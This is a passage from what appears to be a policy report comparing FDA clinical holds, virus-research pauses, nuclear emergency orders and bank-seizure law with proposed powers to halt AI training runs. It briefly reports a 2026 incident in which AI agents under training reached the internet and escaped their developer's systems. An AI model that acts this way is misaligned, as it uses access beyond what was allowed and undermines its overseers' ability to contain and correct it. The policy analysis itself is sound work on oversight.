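4. Testing usually proceeds in three phases, from about 20 to 80 people in the first to several hundred or several thousand in the last. The FDA can impose a hold at any point.

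An ethics committee must also approve the trial and can suspend it independently of the FDA.

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. If the trial has started, the sponsor must stop enrolling people, and current patients normally come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can cover all of a drug's trials or only one.

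The head of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting on that official's behalf, decides whether to impose a hold. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor. It can impose the hold by telephone with a brief explanation, but must send its full reasons in writing within 30 days.

The FDA can put a first-phase trial on hold if it exposes people to an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the doctors running it are unqualified, if the information given to those doctors is misleading, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. In later phases, it can stop a trial whose design clearly cannot answer its research question.

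The FDA can stop a trial because it lacks the information to tell whether the drug is dangerous. This gives it a much stronger position than the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary, who would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor must correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA that the trial can proceed. A sponsor that disagrees can sue or ask the FDA to reconsider. Regenxbio, a gene-therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds that it said had come without warning or a reasoned explanation, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). The FDA lifted the hold two months later.

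### How often the FDA imposes holds

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications to test drugs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of the applications put on hold became active within a year. The rate varies by type of product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that, up to 2020, about a quarter of applications to test plant-based drugs ended their first review on hold or withdrawn.

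The total number of holds is higher, because the FDA also stops trials that have already begun. Pink Sheet counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years, and 121 of them covered only part of the research. The centre for vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products imposed 115 in calendar year 2022. A letter to the FDA from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2023), gives an average of 664 holds a year across the agency from 2017 to 2021. That is more than Pink Sheet's figures would allow for any of those years, so the holds must have been counted differently.

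Data on how long holds last are less complete. One study examined 33 publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022. The FDA had lifted about 80% of them by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. The true average is probably longer, because this figure excludes holds still in place. The most common trigger was a serious side effect or a patient's death.

At the $6 million a day used earlier for 100,000 chips, a 6.2-month hold would cost an AI developer about $1.1 billion if the chips stood idle.

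### Two opposite defaults

A drug trial may begin if the FDA does not object, but a trial on hold may resume only when the FDA allows it. The FDA must answer a sponsor's complete response to the hold within 30 days, but the trial stays on hold if the answer is late.

The second default affects real trials. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* records 288 sponsor responses to holds in fiscal year 2024, of which the agency answered 263 on time. In the other 25 cases, the sponsor had to keep waiting. If a missed deadline had lifted the hold, those trials could have resumed before the FDA decided whether the sponsor had fixed the problem.

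The first default protects sponsors from a backlog. The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 new applications in 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. If silence meant refusal, a staff shortage would delay all of them, including the large majority that the FDA has no reason to stop. Under the actual rule, a shortage is more likely to endanger volunteers, because an unsafe trial could begin before anyone has read the application properly.

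FDA officials can avoid that danger by imposing a hold when they run out of time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that questions tend to arrive around the 29th day and that some trials never come off hold after several rounds of them. The members of Congress objected in their letter to the use of holds to gain time for review. The FDA can justify such a hold by saying it lacks information, and the trial then stays on hold until the agency responds. A 30-day default therefore protects sponsors less than it appears to if the agency can easily impose a hold.

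Fear of holds also affects what sponsors submit. Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the FDA's biologics centre, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors routinely send too much data, which causes needless delay. He said first-phase trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. But the 30-day review is a small part of those two years. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays in early trials arise at the hospitals and clinics that run them.

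In September, the FDA opened a pilot programme to reduce the number of first-time trials it puts on hold. Outside research institutions will help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives rather than waiting for the full application (FDA, 2026). The FDA keeps its authority over the applications, according to Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026). A regulator of AI training could similarly examine a developer's security and containment before the developer settles every detail of a run.

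The FDA makes an exception to the first default for some emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as patients unconscious after a cardiac arrest. These studies cannot start until the FDA gives written permission.

### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Experiments that give a pathogen a new or stronger ability are called *gain-of-function* research. Supporters said the work would show which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape. Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 strengthened the critics' case. In one of them, dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax.

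On 17 October 2014, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. The government also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying for it.

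The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, decided which of its projects the pause covered. It stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Some of the MERS scientists had been adapting the virus to mice, which do not normally catch it, to test treatments.

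Deciding what an experiment could "reasonably be expected" to produce was difficult. In 2016, NIH concluded that the pause did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That decision became highly controversial after the COVID-19 pandemic began. An official judging a planned training run would have much the same difficulty predicting what it could produce.

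The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after more than three years. Under the framework that replaced it, a health department panel had to review proposals expected to create or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic viruses before the government funded them. The funding agency chose which proposals to refer, and the panel reviewed only a handful in its first few years.

### From review to a funding ban

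A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits funding for seven kinds of research. They include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade the immune system and recreating an extinct pathogen such as the 1918 influenza virus. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy can apply to any biological agent, not only those on a list. An independent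 body will review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed instructions, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which, critics point out, spreads slowly and is treatable. According to the article, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured tighter controls, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

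Both pauses were meant to last until the government had written better rules. The first lasted more than three years, and the projects suspended under the second are still paused more than a year after its original deadline. These delays suggest that AI bills that would pause training until a new department was ready could also lead to long pauses. A three-year pause would span several generations of frontier models. Congress could limit the pause by setting an expiry date, but developers might then resume training under rules that were still inadequate.

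### Research without federal money

The executive branch could impose these pauses quickly, without a new statute, because it controlled the grants. It had no such control over companies or foundations that paid for their own experiments, so in 2014 it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research, and Huxiu reports that binding rules would still need Congress.

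In 2022, scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron coronavirus with an earlier strain. NIH asked whether the scientists should have sought federal review. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had supported some of the tools. The city's health commission had approved the work under local rules, which applied regardless of who paid.

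Federal funding can still give officials some influence over privately funded research at the institutions that receive it. Institutions that accept NIH funding must follow its biosafety rules as a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). According to Mondaq, the July 2026 policy also requires funded institutions to monitor certain research that the government does not pay for. These requirements do not apply to companies without federal grants.

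A 2002 statute regulates some virus research, whether publicly or privately funded. Laboratories must register before they possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they need approval for a few kinds of experiment on them. The statute applies only to listed agents, so it may not cover a new virus that someone makes from an unlisted one.

Frontier developers finance training almost entirely with money from investors and customers, so a funding pause would hardly affect them. The nearest substitute would be a condition in government contracts, such as an agency refusing to buy models from a developer that trained agents without proper containment. But a developer could give up those contracts and continue training, and the government would then need a statute to stop it.

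### Applying the drug-trial rules to a training run

| Feature | Drug trial | Virus experiment | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the start | Animal and laboratory tests with established methods | A prediction of what the altered virus might do | Tests of earlier or smaller models |
| People at risk | Mostly volunteers who have consented | Laboratory staff and possibly the public | Possibly the public |
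| Starting point | The first dose | The experiment, or the release of a grant | Clear for pre-training, often unclear afterwards |
| Main source of money | Usually private, which does not limit the FDA's power | Often federal, which is why a funding pause can work | Almost entirely private |
| Copying the result | The sponsor controls the supply of the drug | Others can repeat published methods if they have the skill and equipment | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them exactly |

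Consent is one of the most important differences. A trial volunteer can weigh the risks and leave, but Hugging Face's staff never agreed to be part of OpenAI's tests. In this respect, a training run that could harm outsiders resembles the emergency research that cannot start merely because the regulator has not objected. The comparison is imperfect because an emergency patient receives the treatment, while a training run harms outsiders only if something goes wrong. Congress could require written permission for runs in which agents have access to outside systems, and let other runs start after 30 days unless an official objected.

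The start date of a large pre-training run is easy to identify, but the start dates of the many rounds of training that follow are much harder. Drug regulation lets a sponsor add later trials to its first application. Once the first trial is allowed, the sponsor can usually begin another after sending the FDA the new plan and getting an ethics committee's approval, without another 30-day wait. A developer could similarly file one application for a model and add plans for later stages of training. The official would then need a power like the FDA's to step in at any time.

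That power depends on officials learning of problems. Drug sponsors must report unexpected serious side effects within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. A similar reporting duty and a power to impose a hold would have given an official a chance to intervene after OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026, if OpenAI had recognised the forbidden access as serious. The official would have needed only to conclude that OpenAI could not yet show that its training systems were contained, not to predict a billion dollars of damage.

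Speed matters more in halting AI training than in halting a drug trial because model weights can be copied quickly. When the FDA terminates an application, the sponsor must recall or dispose of the unused drug. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in about 21 minutes. An official could halt a training run by telephone, as the FDA does with drug trials, but the first call would also have to forbid copying the weights.

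### The argument over an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA-like agency that would keep certain complex algorithms off the market until developers had shown through trials that the algorithms were safe and effective. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop extended the idea to large general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They favoured approval gates at which the developer bears the burden of proof, and admired the FDA's extensive access to company information.

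These proposals mainly concern putting a product on the market. For drugs, that decision comes after the trials, and the regulator's silence never counts as approval. The 30-day rule is the closer model for training because it governs trials, which are run partly to find out what the product does.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several weak points in the comparison between AI and drug regulation. A drug is a defined product, but a frontier model changes with further training and with the tools that others attach to it, so many companies may share responsibility for the result. Regulators also know much less about which harms to expect from AI than from drugs, and some of those harms could spread from one system to others. Carpenter and Ezell still thought approval rules could become more workable with better testing and experience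 with other kinds of AI regulation.

The lack of agreed tests for AI is a serious objection, but drugs once lacked them too. When Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, many drug studies were poor by modern standards. Companies then had to produce better evidence to sell new drugs, and the FDA helped define what evidence counted. A rule on AI training might encourage developers to improve their tests in the same way.

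A new AI agency would probably take longer, however, to learn which warning signs matter. The FDA's drug centre can learn from nearly 2,000 new applications a year, while Epoch AI had identified only 33 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The agency could give each frontier run more attention, but it would have far fewer past cases to learn from.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a different objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot guarantee its safety, so governments should regulate what people do with models. He warned that licensing development would concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain a licence. His argument is strong when the danger comes from a user, such as a criminal who asks a model for help, but weaker for the incidents of 2026, in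 which agents that no customer had yet used broke out of their developer's own systems.

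## Reactor accidents and failing banks: powers assigned after a crisis

Congress strengthened the FDA after the thalidomide disaster, and two later American crises also led to new emergency powers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the government moved emergency authority from a five-member commission to its chairman. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set out who may seize a failing financial company and how fast a court must respond. Officials had improvised during both crises, and later events have partly tested the new rules.

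### Licences and orders for nuclear plants

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners, has issued these licences since 1975.

In 1979 a power company could get a permit to build a nuclear plant before it had finished the design. The full safety review came several years later, when the company applied to operate the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised this arrangement because the company had by then spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make officials reluctant to order major changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since created a combined licence that covers both construction and operation and is issued before construction starts. A review of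 an AI model just before release has the same weakness that the commission described, because the developer has already paid for the training.

The NRC can also intervene after it has granted a licence. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Orders* (2012), an order can change, suspend or revoke a licence, or require someone to stop a particular practice. The commission may issue an order when it considers one necessary for national security, for protecting health, or for minimising danger to life or property. Orders can bind contractors as well as the licence holder.

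The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The company can then request a hearing and ask the hearing officer to suspend the order in the meantime, on the grounds that it rests on suspicion or error rather than "adequate evidence". The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for the hearing on a provisional order.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. No accident had happened. The owner needed the NRC's agreement to restart, and the first reactor came back about two years later. The NRC could point to duties that came with the licence, so it did not have to predict a catastrophe. An AI developer in the United States holds no licence that an official could suspend in this way.

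### Five commissioners and a damaged reactor

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged. Little radiation escaped, and the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny expected fewer than ten additional deaths from cancer, and possibly none.

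A valve of the same type had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency water supply. In 1978 an NRC inspector raised the problem inside the agency, without result for about five months. He then went directly to two of the commissioners, who met him a week before the Three Mile Island accident. As at OpenAI in May 2026, someone in the organisation had noticed an important warning sign, but the people who could act on it did not understand its significance in time.

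The worst confusion came on Friday 30 March, two days into the accident. Some NRC officials misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation. Pennsylvania's radiation experts told the governor, Richard Thornburgh, that nobody needed to do anything. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, suggested that pregnant women and young children leave the area. At about 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh gave that advice to those living within five miles.

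The five commissioners had by then taken over advising the governor. Some of their staff believed that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor would soon contain enough oxygen to explode. This was wrong, and an employee of the reactor's manufacturer and other NRC staff had supplied the correct information, but the commissioners began to prepare new advice on evacuation. They dropped it on Sunday, after national laboratories and two other reactor manufacturers confirmed that so much oxygen could not form. The NRC had misunderstood the state of the reactor for nearly three days.

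Kemeny's panel found that the commissioners had no apparent procedure for reviewing staff recommendations and settling disagreements. They were preoccupied with details of the evacuation and the wording of a press release. Communication improved after Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, arrived at the plant as the only authorised source of information. The panel doubted that five people could run the agency together, let alone manage an emergency.

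That doubt was reasonable, but a single official might have made the same mistake about the hydrogen. An official who trusted the wrong experts and had no colleagues to persuade might even have ordered a large evacuation on Saturday. Putting one person in charge makes a decision faster and shows who is responsible for it, but it doesn't improve the technical advice.

The NRC also gave plant operators contradictory instructions in the following months. On 5 April it told owners of similar reactors to keep at least two cooling pumps running once the emergency water supply came on, but on 26 July it told them to switch the pumps off. An agency that had to give technical orders to AI developers during its first emergency could easily do the same.

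### The 1980 plan

The President's Commission recommended replacing the five-member body with a single administrator in charge of nuclear safety. Congress and the White House rejected that model (House Oversight Committee, 2011). GAO, Congress's audit office, also criticised the commissioners for not clearly defining their own role. But it argued in testimony, summarised in its *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, that a commission was better for deciding policy and that a stronger chairman would improve daily operations.

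Carter's plan followed that division. The commissioners kept policy, rules and formal rulings, and most other functions went to the chairman. After congressional hearings, Carter (1980) amended the plan to make the chairman delegate hiring and daily administration to a senior staff official. The House voted down an attempt to block the plan, and it took effect by 1 October 1980, about 18 months after the accident.

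Section 3 of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* transferred to the chairman all of the commission's functions in an emergency at a facility it licenses or regulates. These include declaring the emergency, issuing orders, deciding specific policies and advising the public. The chairman may delegate them to another commissioner or to staff. The chairman must follow the commission's general policies, keep the other commissioners informed as far as the emergency allows, and give them a complete report afterwards.

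The plan does not define an emergency, set an end date for the chairman's powers, or clearly require the chairman to announce that the powers are in use. These gaps caused a dispute in 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chairman, used emergency powers to direct the agency's response, although the NRC does not license Japanese reactors. In a letter to Senator James Inhofe, published by the NRC (2011), he argued that the agency's operations centre needed one responsible official and that he had acted "in the spirit of" the 1980 plan. The Office of Senator Markey (2011) defended him in a report, citing NRC guidance that gave the chairman sole discretion over when to declare an emergency.

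World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* reports that the NRC's inspector general investigated and found Jaczko had not exceeded his authority, because an earlier chairman had used the same powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also found that the other commissioners had not known which authority Jaczko was using, but had received enough information about what he was doing. Atomic Insights' *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog hostile to Jaczko, highlights the report's finding that his use of the powers did not fit the explicit wording of section 3. The NRC's general counsel conceded that the broader reading "could be debated".

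The practical stakes were low because much of the work was monitoring and communication, which Jaczko could probably have directed anyway. But one chairman's broad reading of the plan had served as precedent for the next without a court ruling on it. The same could happen with a power to halt AI training.

The investigation also found that Jaczko had intimidated staff and tried to control what information reached his colleagues. He once ordered a senior official to change a staff recommendation. This conduct was separate from the emergency, but it shows a risk of relying on a single decision-maker, who may also control the evidence others would need to challenge the decision.

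Federal law now makes it easier to detect when the chairman uses emergency powers. The chairman must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use them, explain why, and then report to the committees at least weekly.

Although authority at the top of the NRC was clear, it was less clear which senior officials below could issue orders. When the agency's Office of the Inspector General audited its orders in 2012, staff could not find a document giving that power to two senior officials, one of whom ran the agency's daily operations. The NRC's lawyers said both had the power, but they had to draw on several documents to make the argument. The auditors warned that this could delay enforcement if a company refused to obey an order.

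### Lehman, AIG and the power to lend

Bank regulators had more experience of emergencies in 2008 than the NRC had in 1979. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits up to a limit, had been closing failed banks since the 1930s. But it could not take over Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, or American International Group (AIG), an insurer. When such a company ran out of money, officials could let it go bankrupt or look for a way to rescue it.

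The main tool for a rescue was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In "unusual and exigent circumstances", it let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lend to almost any company that could not borrow elsewhere. The regional Federal Reserve bank making the loan had to be satisfied that it was adequately secured. In March 2008, the Fed used this power to help JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns.

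Six months later the Fed did not make a similar loan to Lehman, which filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, eventually said they had lacked the legal power to save Lehman because it did not have enough good collateral. But in his first testimony after the bankruptcy, Bernanke emphasised that investors had had time to prepare for it. He later wrote that he and Paulson had been deliberately vague because they feared that admitting they could not help would further damage confidence.

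Economists still disagree about whether the Fed could have lent to Lehman. Laurence Ball of Johns Hopkins University concluded that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan to keep it open, and found no sign that officials had properly examined the question. He also concluded that Paulson had in practice decided against a loan, although the law gave the Treasury Secretary no authority over the Fed's lending. William Cline and Joseph Gagnon of the Peterson Institute judged that Lehman was insolvent and that the Fed had been right to refuse. The statute could not settle the argument because the phrase "secured to the satisfaction" leaves so much to judgment.

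On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return, the government took a stake of nearly 80%. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011. It argued that section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest but not take ownership of a borrower.

In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the government had acted illegally, but awarded Starr nothing. He reasoned that without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017 because any claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. After nearly ten years, there was still no binding ruling on whether the Fed could take the stake. The customer's lawsuit over Anthropic's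 models also ended without an answer to the main legal question, but within weeks.

Officials stretched another law in October 2008. Since 1991, the FDIC has normally had to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means not protecting deposits above the insured limit. *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (Skinner, 2025) explains that Congress allowed an exception when following this rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the president.

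The exception was written for individual troubled banks. The FDIC used it to guarantee new debt across the banking industry, including debt of banks' parent companies, and to offer unlimited insurance on certain accounts. At their peaks, the two guarantees covered about $350 billion of debt and $800 billion of deposits. They helped reopen the debt markets, and the FDIC's chair at the time, Sheila Bair, considered them a good model for a future crisis. Regulators had relied on the exception partly because they feared Congress would not vote for more money. Congress's audit office later concluded that Congress had not intended the exception to remove so many restrictions.

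### Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote much of American financial law. Title II lets the government seize and wind up a large financial company whose bankruptcy would endanger the whole system. It is a power to put the company into receivership, which means that the FDIC takes control, sells what it can and pays creditors in order of priority. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* and the neighbouring section on judicial review set out the procedure:

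1. **Two boards vote.** At least two-thirds of the members then serving on each of the FDIC's and the Fed's boards must recommend a seizure in writing. For a company that mainly trades securities, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve.
2. **The Treasury Secretary decides.** After consulting the president, the Secretary must make seven findings. Among them are that the company has defaulted or is in danger of doing so, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
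3. **The company responds.** If its directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC at once. If they refuse, the Secretary must file a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington.
4. **A judge has 24 hours.** The company can oppose the petition at a confidential hearing. If the judge has not ruled 24 hours after receiving it, the petition succeeds automatically and the FDIC can take over.
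5. **The company can appeal, but the seizure goes ahead.** It has 30 days to appeal, and no court may suspend the decision in the meantime.
6. **Others check the decision afterwards.** The Secretary must explain it to congressional leaders within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment, the FDIC must report within 60 days, and Congress's audit office must review it. The receivership normally ends after three years.

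Under the U.S. Code, the judge considers only whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the business is a financial company and that it is in default or danger of default. The judge does not review the finding that the company's failure would threaten the financial system, even though that threat is the main reason for using Title II. If the government loses, the judge must give reasons immediately, and the Secretary can correct the petition and refile it.

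Lawmakers made the process this fast because creditors who learn that officials are about to seize a company will try to withdraw their money first, and may bring down the company before the judge has ruled. For the same reason, anyone who recklessly reveals a petition can go to prison for up to five years. This speed and secrecy also leave creditors and shareholders, who may lose everything, with no chance to argue against the seizure beforehand. Several states challenged Title II on constitutional grounds, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case as premature. No court has ruled on whether the 24-hour default is constitutional.

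The two post-crisis rules answer the seven questions very differently:

| Question | The NRC chairman's emergency power | Title II |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | One official | Two boards, the Treasury Secretary and, if the company objects, a judge |
| Which act does it reach? | Anything the commission could do in an emergency, including orders | Seizure and liquidation of a financial company |
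| What is the trigger? | An emergency at a licensed facility, which the plan does not define | Seven findings, including default or danger of default |
| How fast? | At once | No deadline for the votes, then 24 hours for the judge |
| What is the default? | The plan sets no end date | If the judge is silent, the seizure goes ahead |
| Who reviews it? | The commission receives a report afterwards, and courts can review NRC orders | A judge considers two questions beforehand, and appeal courts consider the same two |
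| Are others shut out? | The other commissioners lose their emergency functions | Title II replaces bankruptcy law once the FDIC takes over |

The difference partly reflects what had gone wrong in each crisis. At Three Mile Island, too many people gave advice and nobody was clearly in charge, so the government gave the power to one person. In 2008, a few officials made enormous decisions on disputed legal authority, so Congress required several bodies to agree. The difference also reflects how hard each power is to reverse, since a reactor can restart after an unnecessary shutdown, but a company cannot easily recover once the government has sold its business.

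### The weekend of 12 March 2023

Officials had never used Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act before March 2023, and they did not use it that month, when they faced the largest bank failures since 2008.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. It had put much of their money into long-term government bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it tried to raise capital to cover the losses. Alarmed depositors withdrew about a quarter of their money, faster than in any earlier bank run. On Friday, California's bank regulator closed the bank and handed it to the FDIC. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had also been losing deposits.

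That Sunday, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen used the 1991 exception for both banks, on the recommendation of the FDIC and the Fed, which let the FDIC protect all depositors, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000. The Fed also announced an emergency programme under section 13(3) that let any bank borrow against its government bonds at face value for up to a year. A bond that would have sold for $85, for example, could secure a $100 loan.

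Title II did not apply because it excludes insured banks, which the FDIC already has the power to close. The failures are therefore little evidence of whether Title II works. Nobody knows whether two boards would vote in time to seize a large nonbank company, or whether a judge would rule within 24 hours instead of letting the default take effect. The separate exception is a better test because Congress had rewritten it in response to its use in 2008.

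### Did the rules constrain anyone?

Skinner, a law professor at the Wharton School, argues that officials got around Congress in 2023. Dodd-Frank limited the exception to banks that the FDIC had already taken over. A wider guarantee of deposits and bank debt requires a different procedure under the U.S. Code. Both boards must find by a two-thirds vote that a "liquidity event" exists, the Treasury Secretary must consent in writing, and Congress must then approve the programme in a joint resolution. Officials skipped this procedure, and in Skinner's view they achieved much the same result by combining the exception for two banks with cheap loans for all the others.

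She traces the problem to vague language. Dodd-Frank uses "financial stability" 108 times and "systemic risk" 39 times without defining either, so officials can largely decide for themselves when the condition for acting is met. She accepts that the intervention may have prevented worse damage, but worries that depositors and lenders now expect a rescue in every panic and so have less reason to avoid badly run banks. Congress had tried to reduce this *moral hazard* in 1991 and again in 2010.

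Her account also contains much of the material for a reply. Both boards made recommendations and the Treasury Secretary decided, as the law required. Both banks were already in receivership, which satisfied the limit Congress had added. The FDIC had to recover its losses through a charge on other banks, and Congress's audit office reviewed the decision. In 2008 the FDIC had directly guaranteed the debts of banks that were still open, but in 2023 open banks instead received loans for which they had to pledge collateral.

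The 2010 rules may even have encouraged the breadth that Skinner dislikes. After the AIG rescue, Congress barred the Fed from using section 13(3) to save a single failing company. Emergency loans now need the Treasury Secretary's approval and must be part of a programme open to many borrowers. Because the Fed could no longer arrange a special loan for one troubled bank, it offered loans to all banks.

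The critics are right that the written rules did not stop officials from reaching a result that Congress had tried to reserve for itself, but the rules did change how officials reached it. In 2008, people argued about whether anyone had the legal power to act and who had made the decision about Lehman. In 2023, each decision had a named official, a recorded vote and a statute behind it, and people argued about whether Congress would have approved. That dispute is much narrower, and Congress can resolve it by amending the law.

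The procedure officials avoided was also the slowest. They wanted to reassure depositors before banks opened on Monday, and a vote of both houses of Congress would have been very hard to arrange over a weekend. Two boards and a cabinet secretary managed to decide in that time. If lawmakers attach an approval step to an emergency power, and the step takes longer than the emergency allows, they should expect officials to look for another way to act. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to rule out such alternatives, but it would work better if the permitted procedure were fast enough to use.

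### Applying these rules to AI training

The first order to halt a training run is more like a reactor shutdown than a bank seizure, because it may have to take effect within minutes and the developer can resume if the order was a mistake. Both are good reasons to let one official issue it, as the FRONTIER Act would. A long halt, or an order to delete a model's weights, is more like Title II, because it could destroy much of a company's value. That risk supports the provisional measures in Anthropic's June framework, under which an official's order would lapse unless a court upheld it. A board's vote could provide the same check.

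A one-day court deadline would suit a halt in training. In 24 hours, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would complete only about 4% of 10^26 operations, so stopping a run a day late or wrongly pausing it for a day would usually matter little. Letting the order stand if the judge misses the deadline is also easier to defend for a pause than for liquidating a company, as long as the order soon expires.

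The judge would need a question that someone can answer in a day. Under Title II, that question is whether a company's assets exceed its debts, which accountants can estimate, and the FDIC and the Fed already hold much of the evidence. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a half-trained model is. A law could instead have the judge decide a simpler question of fact, such as whether the model reached the internet without permission or the developer omitted a required safeguard. The official would still judge how serious the danger was, much as the Treasury Secretary does under Title II.

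Advance notice is more dangerous for AI than for finance. Under Title II, a financial company gets notice before the hearing, but the company cannot move its buildings, staff and debts out of reach in a day. Model weights are much easier to move, so a ban on copying them would have to start when the official filed the petition, even if training continued until the judge ruled. Once the weights were secure, there would be little reason to keep the case secret as Title II does, because an AI company has no depositors who might panic.

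Closing a bank or shutting down a damaged reactor also leaves operations that someone must keep running. The FDIC moved Silicon Valley Bank's deposits to a temporary bank that it ran itself, so that customers could still make payments. A damaged reactor needs cooling for months after it shuts down. An unfinished model has no customers, and its chips do no harm when idle. An official can therefore stop a training run without having the power to take it over, although halting internal use of the model might interrupt work that depends on it.

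The FDIC's experience would be the hardest thing for an AI authority to copy. More than 1,600 American banks failed between 1980 and 1994, and the FDIC has closed hundreds more since, so its staff knew how to take over Silicon Valley Bank in a day. An authority over AI training might use its power once in several years, against companies that know far more about the technology than it does. The NRC also gets little practice, because serious reactor accidents are rare. It makes up for this partly by rehearsing emergencies with plant operators and keeping its own inspectors at every plant. Before it ever issued an order, an AI authority could run drills in which a developer has to halt a real training job and prove that no copies of the model have left the building. It could also station inspectors where they would see the first warning signs.

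## Rules in advance compared with improvised authority

The table puts the cases through the same seven questions. "Silence" means that the authority takes no further decision.

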